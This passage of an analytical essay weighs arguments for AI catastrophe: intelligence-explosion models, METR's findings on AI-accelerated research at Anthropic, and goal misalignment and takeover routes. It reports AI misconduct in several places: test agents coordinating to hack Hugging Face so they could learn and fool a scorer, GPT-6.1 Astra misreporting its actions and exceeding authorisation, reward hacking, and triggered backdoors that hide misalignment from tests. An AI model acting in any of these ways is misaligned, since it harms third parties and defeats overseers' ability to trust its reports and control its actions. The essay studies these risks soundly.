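These figures show that β is greater than zero, but ruling out an explosion requires β to be greater than λ, and the chip figures suggest it is smaller. Chips doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Research productivity fell 18-fold, so keeping up a steady pace took about 18 times the research effort, or just over four doublings. If the chips themselves had been doing the research, the supply of labour would have doubled 21 times when the work needed only about four doublings. In the model's terms, λ/β is about 5.

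Solomonoff imagined computers doing the research behind Moore's law. If the first doubling of their speed took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so their speed would become infinite after four years. In the chip figures, each doubling takes about 14% more work than the last. If we include that increase and assume no duplicated effort, the doublings take 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, for a total of 4.7 years instead of 4.

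Nobody should expect this to happen, because chip research also requires factories that take years to build, and there are physical limits to how small and fast a transistor can be. AI software may also have a quite different β from chips. But Thorstad's evidence about falling productivity is compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown. We can learn even less about the loop from the drug figures, because a new blood-pressure pill doesn't help anyone discover the next drug.

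Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is stronger. The chip calculation covers 21 doublings of one technology, and we can't predict the next 21 from it with certainty. But even if he is entirely right, superintelligence could still arrive slowly, because his argument is about the speed of intelligence growth, not its limit.

### Experiments need computers

The simple model assumes that more research labour is always useful. In practice, researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes both:

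software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With fixed compute, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). A company needs about 3.5 times the labour to double the speed. The exponent 0.55 corresponds to λ in the standard model, so if compute stays fixed, β has to be below 0.55 for growth to accelerate. More efficient software might relax this limit by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips, but only if they can learn enough about large models from small experiments.

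The formula also assumes that labour can always partly substitute for compute. Suppose instead that each idea takes 10 days of thinking and coding followed by 10 days of running an experiment, and that nobody can shorten the experiment. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, each idea takes 11 days instead of 20, so research is 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking and coding would only double the speed. Greenblatt's formula has no such limit, and under it a million-fold increase in labour would make progress about 2,000 times as fast.

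Which assumption is better probably depends on how far AI has already sped up the work. At first, better researchers can choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale or spot a bug before it wastes a week of computing. These savings must run out at some point, but it isn't clear where. We therefore can't infer much about thousandfold speed-ups from estimates made with today's modest ones.

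### Why the length of a round matters

Equations like the standard model treat progress as continuous, with every tiny improvement feeding back immediately. Ord instead divides progress into separate rounds, because someone has to design a better AI model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of a round the *generation time*.

Ord proves that capability becomes infinite by some finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

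- the times of all the rounds add up to a finite total, and
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

The second condition is easy to meet. In the logarithmic row of the first table, the gains shrink from 10 points to 5, 3.3 and 2.5. They add up to only about 75 points after a thousand rounds, but their total has no upper limit. If the first round took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds would fit into 24 months, and capability would go to infinity within that time. The first condition is much harder to meet. If every round takes at least some minimum time, even a single day, only a finite number can happen before any given date, so capability stays finite however large the gains are.

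Ever-shorter rounds don't guarantee that capability becomes infinite in finite time, either. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length still grows without limit.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but improving a model's initial training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements if the slow loops made no progress. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) considered AI that keeps shortening its own training time, and Ord reports that they don't expect the shortening to continue indefinitely either.

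This result rules out infinite capability but still allows very fast growth, so it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about such growth. Suppose each round always takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, all within two and a half years. Even with ordinary exponential growth, a system that doubled its capability every month would improve about 4,000-fold in a year.

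If an explosion happens, Ord expects it to come in phases. Progress starts out exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, growth is exponential again but much faster, until progress levels off near some ceiling. We can't judge from early acceleration how far this would go. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, many economic models would project infinite capability by a fixed date, but capability could keep rising in that pattern forever without becoming infinite.

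### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The first phase may have begun. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week study of research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR staff examined internal benchmark scores, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the result quoted in The Indian Express, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

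The evidence includes three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October and make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue this.

The estimated size of the acceleration depends on the method. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate under different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall judgement is that progress is probably about twice as fast, but could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also warned that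 the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent change look larger than it was.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning, which is a bigger problem for them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. So seeing the removed evidence might not settle the matter, even for a careful reader.

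Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it hadn't reached this threshold, and in September it still reported no sustained doubling. METR's study came out after both statements. METR also reviewed the August report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

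Anthropic told prospective investors in the same week as METR's report that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks the company has already crossed it. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval that extends well to either side of 2, so the measurement can't show which is right. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands relative to the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

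### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Faster progress alone isn't evidence of a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. A new training method like this can speed up progress whether people or AI do the research.

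METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think factors like these could have sustained it.

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but Tadepalli objects that its estimate leaves out the compute researchers use for *experiments*. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more computing power to test their extra ideas. Including experiment compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, by his calculation. If we simply divide the increase from 1 to 1.9 in proportion to each share, 80% means AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, while a share below 50% means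 less than 1.45 times.

This is partly a dispute about how to assign credit, since Anthropic might not have bought the extra compute if AI hadn't made it more useful, but it does affect forecasts. A company can copy an AI researcher as often as its chips allow, but copying doesn't give it more chips for experiments. If experiments account for much of the gain, the loop needs a growing supply of hardware, and governments could slow it by restricting the compute that companies use for research.

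Cotra uses the doubling in the speed of overall progress to estimate how much AI must be helping. Overall progress combines better methods with more training compute, and AI has sped up only the methods. If methods used to supply half of the growth, they would have to advance three times as fast for the total to double. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need to run experiments, and if labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed of progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. AI must then have multiplied labour four- to ninefold. She raises this to about tenfold because the easy ideas have also been running out faster. Tadepalli's argument would lower the figure a good deal, since a company that also triples its experimental compute needs only three times the labour to make methods advance three times as fast.

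Other evidence about individual researchers is rather weak. In an informal poll, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That agrees with Cotra's figure, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

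Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used the figure to estimate the overall speed-up for researchers. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

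### Will the acceleration compound?

Anthropic's index rose about twice as fast after October 2025 as before. Even if the faster pace lasts, it could be a one-time speedup. An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, which a single speedup can't show.

However, Cotra points out that even staying at the new speed takes more help from AI each year. Suppose that research labour used to double every year, just enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. At twice the pace of progress, ideas get harder to find twice as fast, so labour has to quadruple every year. If hiring still only doubles it, AI's contribution must double every year to keep progress from slowing. So if the doubled pace lasts for several years without faster growth in compute, the loop will have been getting stronger throughout.

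Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Naam, by contrast, estimates that the feedback loop from AI doing AI research is 5 to 10 times too weak to produce an explosion, a gap of two or three doublings. Anthropic's employees reported twice the productivity gain from the newest internal model that they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Naam's gap could close within a couple of years if real gains grew at close to that rate, but it could last much longer if the self-reports mostly reflect enthusiasm for a new tool.

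METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it said it wasn't confident in its assessment. It also didn't rule out a slowdown after those 12 months, and that later period matters most for deciding whether AI that does AI research can outrun diminishing returns.

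### Fast assistants and unattended researchers

METR's findings seem hard to reconcile with OpenAI's records, which show that in October agents succeeded on only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If AI is still this unreliable, it is unclear how it could double the pace of research at a rival company.

An assistant that often fails can still be very useful. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and asking an agent to do it and checking the result takes ten minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher does the rest by hand, the average task takes about 107 minutes, which is 1.7 times as fast. Even if asking and checking took no time, the speed-up on these tasks could not exceed 1.85. By this arithmetic, researchers could not achieve a twelvefold gain unless they split the work into shorter tasks, ran many agents at once, or had much better models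 than OpenAI's agents were using.

An agent's mistakes do far more damage when no one checks its work. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which an agent gets right 80% of the time, and every step depends on the one before. An agent working alone finishes the project without an error only 11% of the time. If a researcher checks each step and has the agent redo any that fail, the agent needs 12 or 13 attempts on average to complete all ten steps, and the project nearly always succeeds. Agents that could reliably find their own mistakes wouldn't need the researcher, which is one reason the weakness in judgement that METR found in November matters so much for the loop.

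At Anthropic, people still direct the research, and most of the acceleration comes from AI that assists them. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work will play a larger role soon, and OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028. While people remain in the loop, a round of research can't be shorter than the time they need to choose a direction, check results and decide what to do next. Removing them would allow shorter rounds, but only if the agents' unchecked mistakes didn't waste more time than the people had taken.

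## Would a superintelligence have goals we would reject?

Faster research would make AI systems more capable, but it wouldn't settle what they use their capabilities for. The Goals premise, that it may well pursue ends its makers would reject, combines several claims:

- the system pursues goals at all, and consistently enough to be dangerous;
- training leaves it with goals other than the ones its developers intended;
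- the difference matters once the system is very capable.

A sceptic might give the claim about having goals an 80% chance, and each of the other two a 50% chance if the claims before it are true, which would give the premise a 20% chance of being true. Most objections lower one of these numbers, but not to zero, so someone can seriously doubt every step and still find the risk worth worrying about.

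### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This contradicts many people's first reaction, which is that a system clever enough to outwit humanity would also be wise enough not to harm it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding good means to an end, and that skill doesn't determine the end. If a programmer reversed the sign of a chess engine's scores, the engine would search just as skilfully for ways to lose.

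The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for this kind of intelligence. According to Bales and colleagues, Müller and Cannon argue that AI could threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. Such a system would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep its original goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history were capable of reflection and still threatened large parts of humanity. It is also unclear why a system would need to reflect on its goals to be dangerous if great skill at hacking or military strategy is enough.

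The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. It refutes the argument that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it doesn't establish how likely a real system is to have bad ones. Developers' intentions, training data and technical limits all constrain an AI system's goals, so we can't treat them as a random draw from all possible goals.

### Why most goals make power useful

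*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that certain subgoals, such as getting resources and staying switched on, help with many different final goals. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system that aims to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers, and it can't prove anything if someone turns it off.

Goals that seem compatible can conflict. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they are rivals if each project might fail for lack of energy.

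Critics have challenged individual subgoals. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a system may be unable to control the goals of an improved successor, and so may treat self-improvement as a risk. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that only some of the proposed subgoals are convergent, though he assumes that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Some goals, such as doing nothing, give an AI no reason to seek power.

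Even where instrumental convergence holds, a subgoal can be useful without anyone pursuing it. Money helps with almost everything people want, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other things and might get caught. Instrumental convergence implies that a capable system with a large, open-ended goal would have a reason to resist correction, unless something else in its goals outweighed that reason, but it doesn't show that training produces such systems.

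### What does "goal-directed" mean?

Grace thinks the usual argument switches between different meanings of "goal-directed". The dangerous kind of system is close to a *utility maximiser*, which always takes the action that scores highest on one fixed scale. No physical system can do this perfectly, because the calculations are too hard, so Grace calls every real goal-directed system a "pseudo-agent". Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, funding research and building a mining empire.

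A useful AI system might be more like a thermostat than an agent that looks for every possible way to achieve its goal. Grace describes a robot that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of "if this, then do that" rules. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to make the house tidy, and it would have no tendency to turn itself into something that did. An AI that manages a supermarket chain might plan, forecast and negotiate as a good manager does, without trying to seize control of everything that affects profits.

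She also doubts that the market favours extreme goal-directedness. If strong maximisers cause nasty side effects, customers have a reason to avoid them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Another common argument is that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, which would push it toward being a maximiser. Grace shows that the repair can fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, treats bananas and oranges as equal, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. These preferences are circular, and they stay circular if the system notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to treat those two as equal. Grace suspects that most repairs do better than this one, but the argument doesn't show how far or how fast the process goes.

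The best reply starts from what people want AI to do. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* uses "aim" in a modest sense, in which the chess computer Deep Blue aimed at checkmate because it chose moves that fitted a plan to get there. An assistant asked to find "a great TV for a great price" could choose emails, payments and phone calls in the same way, and a misleading email might help it succeed. Developers will want assistants that succeed in situations nobody foresaw, where fixed rules stop working.

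The market has since moved in the direction Cold Takes expected. In 2022, Grace could reasonably imagine that most demand would be for tools that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture. By 2026, companies were selling agents that work unaided for hours, and measuring progress by the length of the tasks these agents could finish. This makes it hard to argue that future systems won't pursue goals at all, but it is still unclear whether they will pursue a single goal as consistently as the most alarming scenarios require.

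### Failure as a hot mess

Powerful AI might instead fail by being erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test this idea by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is error that changes. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an incoherence of zero, because it makes the same error every time. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 100%. If it answers 100 or 120 equally often, its average is 110, so its squared bias and variance are both 100 and its incoherence is 50%.

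Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Among Qwen3 models of different sizes, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers predict that AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

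This is evidence against assuming that every failure is part of a clever plan. But a system can make random errors while pursuing a consistent goal, just as a weak chess player blunders unpredictably while trying to win.

Random errors also tend to cancel out when many attempts are combined. If a model has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100, averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 10 and leaves the bias unchanged, so incoherence falls from 50% to 9%. Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers reduced incoherence. A large group of AI systems that check each other's work could therefore be much more consistent than any one of them, including in pursuing a wrong goal. Averaging can't be applied to irreversible actions, because they can't be repeated.

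### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers mostly don't write goals into a modern AI system. They reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, and the system changes in response. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong.

In *reward misspecification*, the reward doesn't match what the developers want. One system trained to play a boat-racing game was rewarded for scoring points. It steered in circles, collecting points over and over, and never tried to win the race.

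In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct but the system learns a goal that only works in the training environment. Researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid attacks from monsters, and it learned to pick up shields. When they moved it to an environment without monsters, it kept collecting shields, though they were now useless.

Human judges are sometimes mistaken, and training on their approval can teach a model to repeat their mistakes. Suppose a model knows the truth and its grader is right about 95% of questions. A model that always tells the truth gets approval 95% of the time, while one that says whatever the grader believes gets it every time. Training then favours matching the grader's beliefs, even though nobody wanted to teach that. The advantage is small, and a model may settle on honesty first because it is the simpler rule. Cold Takes also assumes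 that developers take no specific countermeasures. Under those assumptions, more training of the same kind won't remove the pressure to tell people what they want to hear, because that pressure comes from the grading itself.

### Small differences in values

Perfect alignment may be unnecessary. Grace points out that humans have different values from one another, and that the same person might reach different conclusions by reflecting at a different time. A future shaped by an AI whose values fall within this range needn't be worse than one shaped by other people. Laws and incentives also keep many people with bad values from doing much harm, though Grace expects these to work less well on more capable systems.

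Grace thinks AI could get quite close to human values by learning from examples. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, because if an AI's values left out something like boredom, the best future by those values might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet programs that learn from photographs rarely leave out the nose. People leave things out when they write a list from memory, but a system that learns from many examples makes different mistakes.

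The kind of mistake matters. Suppose people care equally about ten things, each of which becomes less valuable the more of it they have. A system that gave one of them a weight of 9% instead of 10% would provide roughly a tenth less of it, which hardly anyone would notice, but a system that gave it no weight would provide none. That would be worse the more resources the system controlled.

The answer therefore depends partly on whether training gives slightly wrong weights to the things people value or leaves some of them out entirely. Grace's example of AI-generated faces is evidence for slight errors in weighting, and the boat race is an example of leaving something out.

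The analogy with faces has a weakness, because anyone can inspect a generated face, while people can observe a system's behaviour but not its goals. The model that tells graders what they believe must understand human opinions very well, but it uses that understanding to get approval. An AI system could therefore learn human values as accurately as it learns faces without making them its goals. Grace recognises a version of this problem, in which a system that understood its situation might pretend to have the intended goals until people gave it more freedom. Its real goals could then be almost anything. If training avoids producing such a system, she finds it plausible that the remaining difference between an AI's goals and the intended ones will be very small.

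### Short-term goals

Grace argues that taking over the world makes sense only for a system that cares enough about the distant future. For example, a player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time getting rich. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to build AI that does. Grace grants that training for short-term goals might still produce long-term ones.

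One reply is that companies are already extending AI systems' time horizons for commercial reasons. An AI that runs a research programme has to care about results months away, or at least act as though it does. That is far short of caring about the next century, but a system that could gain control quickly could do serious damage without such a long view. Grace's objection is still a good one where power would accumulate slowly, unless systems with short tasks hand their work on to others.

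### Bad code and bad advice

Experiments can test whether training produces goals or habits that developers didn't intend. Some study *emergent misalignment*, in which extra training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they expected. It also told users that AI should enslave humans, suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying husband, and praised Nazi ideology. On selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

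In the control experiments, training on secure code didn't have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user asked for it, for example for a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code. Secretly giving someone dangerous code implies a malicious author, and the model may learn to act like that author in general.

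*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. The researchers searched Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, for a pattern of internal activity that existed before the bad training and carried the broad misalignment. When they blocked this pattern throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the pattern to a model with no bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

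The rate of misaligned answers depends a lot on the test. GPT-4o's rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The model also gave more misaligned answers when the format of the question resembled the training data. In the usual procedure, an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 and counts anything below 30 as misaligned, so a different judge or cutoff changes the result.

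In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models after training on each of thirteen datasets. They used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to discrimination, and left out items too close to the training task. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could behave badly in quite different ways. Similar training on good answers produced almost no misalignment, so the test questions probably weren't causing the effect.

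This is good evidence that training can change far more than developers intend, but weaker evidence that it produces dangerous goals. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and a model that recommends a hitman to one user and expired medicine to another isn't carrying out a plan. The setting is also artificial, since for this to happen by accident, a company would have to train its model on thousands of uniformly bad examples without noticing.

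### Reward hacking and hidden triggers

*Reward hacking* is a more realistic starting point. It means getting a high reward in a way the developers didn't want, for example by changing a program's tests so that broken code passes. Models discover such tricks during ordinary training. According to Domingues and colleagues, two teams showed in 2025 that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment. Taylor's team produced it with reward hacks on harmless tasks, and MacDiarmid's team found it in the kind of reinforcement learning companies use to make their products. Learning to cut corners in training could therefore affect how a model behaves elsewhere.

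Testing may fail to reveal misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. Domingues and colleagues describe work in which attempts to fix the misalignment hid it instead, so models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts.

In the trigger experiment, researchers planted the condition themselves, and responding to a word is much simpler than working out that a conversation is a test. But in both cases, if good behaviour depends on a feature that every test shares, testers will see only good behaviour.

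### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour on site at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

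Stealing the answers doesn't seem to have been the agents' main motive, because they had already found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks as instructed. They believed that an automated scorer would check their method, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have handed in their answers and received full marks.

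Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
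| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI that did the analysis, had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it gave a misleading account.

The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions, and sometimes that it might be unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent alerted one.

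The setting was artificial in some respects. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards for the test, and perhaps 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break in the required way, which gave agents a strong incentive to cheat. But the victim was a real company, and nobody had built either model to misbehave.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. A commenter on the essay attributes the incident to the system simply trying very hard to complete its task.

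The plainer explanation fits most of the evidence, but it does little to refute the Goals premise. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill at a specified kind of hacking, but the agents pursued a passing score. That goal was unintended, like the boat's goal of scoring points, and it led them to seek access and login details, much as instrumental convergence predicts. They didn't need to hate humans or want power for its own sake to do this.

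It also fits less well with how the agents treated each other. Some accepted near-certain failure at their own task to run experiments that might help the rest, and agents nearing the end of their run passed their work to others. One researcher noted that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases. If that is the cause, the agents may have generalised a useful habit to a situation where nobody wanted it. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

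Many agents with limited tasks kept up the same unintended project for days, which counts against treating either the hot-mess view or Grace's point about short-term goals as a complete answer. Their planning was weaker than their persistence, since they often had no clear idea how the attack would help.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The evidence is therefore not limited to one incident in an unusual test, which could be a fluke. We can't calculate a rate without knowing how many times the agents behaved well.

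In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in the company's tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed users' authorisation without asking.

The model had also got better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it is hard to balance persistence with staying within permitted limits. This complicates Grace's argument that customers will restrain goal-directedness. Customers dislike agents that exceed their authority, but they also dislike agents that give up, and training against one fault can make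 the other worse.

The decision is also evidence that developers can catch such problems and act on them. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. That may work, but the training could also teach a model to avoid only the violations that OpenAI's tests detect.

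Other results from the same period were more reassuring. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5.5 "low" for misalignment, and in an August 2026 study automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. A company's rating of its own model deserves less weight than an outside review, but it suggests that making models more capable doesn't inevitably produce the faults in Astra. The August result is encouraging for known failures but has less bearing on unnoticed ones. Whether such repairs can keep up with AI progress is a separate question.

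### From today's models to superintelligence

Today's incidents are a poor guide to a superintelligence's goals. Developers can remove impossible tasks from a test and close the gaps that let agents communicate, and future systems may learn quite differently. Emergent misalignment was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and nearly absent in weaker models, but a few models are weak evidence of a trend, particularly when the behaviour isn't goal-directed.

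Human judges' mistakes give a better reason to worry about much more capable systems. If a grader is right about 95% of questions, a model gains five percentage points of approval by saying what the grader believes instead of the truth. If harder work lowers the grader's accuracy to 70%, the gain rises to 30 points. Training on human approval therefore rewards deception more strongly as AI gets further ahead of its judges. Proof checkers and AI assistants could keep the judges accurate for longer, though people would need to know that the assistants were honest.

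A more capable system would also better understand what its developers meant. This should reduce misunderstandings, such as mistaking scoring points for winning, but understanding the intent doesn't make the system follow it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already recognised that they were breaking their instructions.

Cold Takes compares the risk to a coup, which is hard to observe in advance because its planners hide what they are doing. Sceptics can fairly object that this makes the premise too easy to defend, because bad behaviour confirms it and good behaviour might be a disguise. Behavioural tests can't fully answer that objection, since a system with good goals and one that has learned what testers look for could give the same answers. Examining the model's internals might answer it. The persona study found an internal cause of misalignment and blocked it, but in a small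 model with a fault that researchers had deliberately introduced.

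## Could a system with such goals get its way?

If people can switch off a misaligned system or retrain it, its goals are mostly a problem for its owners. The Success premise is that the system would probably get its way despite attempts to stop it. To do so, it would need computing power to run on, money, and people or machines to do physical work. It would also have to avoid correction for as long as its plans took, and have an advantage over its opponents big enough to outweigh everything they have that it lacks.

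A system smarter than a human would still face governments, armies and companies that own the power stations and data centres and have AI of their own. Grace calls human-level capability a moving target because people become more capable as their AI tools improve. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with image-generating software. She expects agents to keep an advantage over people with tools mainly in brief, fast tasks, where passing work back and forth wastes time. For a large project such as advanced scientific research, the gap could be small.

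AI could take control away from people in three quite different ways:

- In a *sudden takeover*, one system far ahead of all others seizes control before anyone can organise against it.
- In *joint action*, no single copy is overwhelming, but a great many copies work together.
- In *gradual disempowerment*, nobody attacks anybody. People hand over work and decisions until they can no longer influence what happens.

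A sudden takeover requires an enormous lead in ability. Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI be cheaper or better than people at most jobs.

### Does intelligence bring power?

Much of the disagreement about takeover comes from different views about what drives progress. One view, close to those of Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, is that individual cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck. On this view, once machines exceed people at enough cognitive skills, the economy could double every few months or even weeks, and the machines would soon have technology that nobody else could match.

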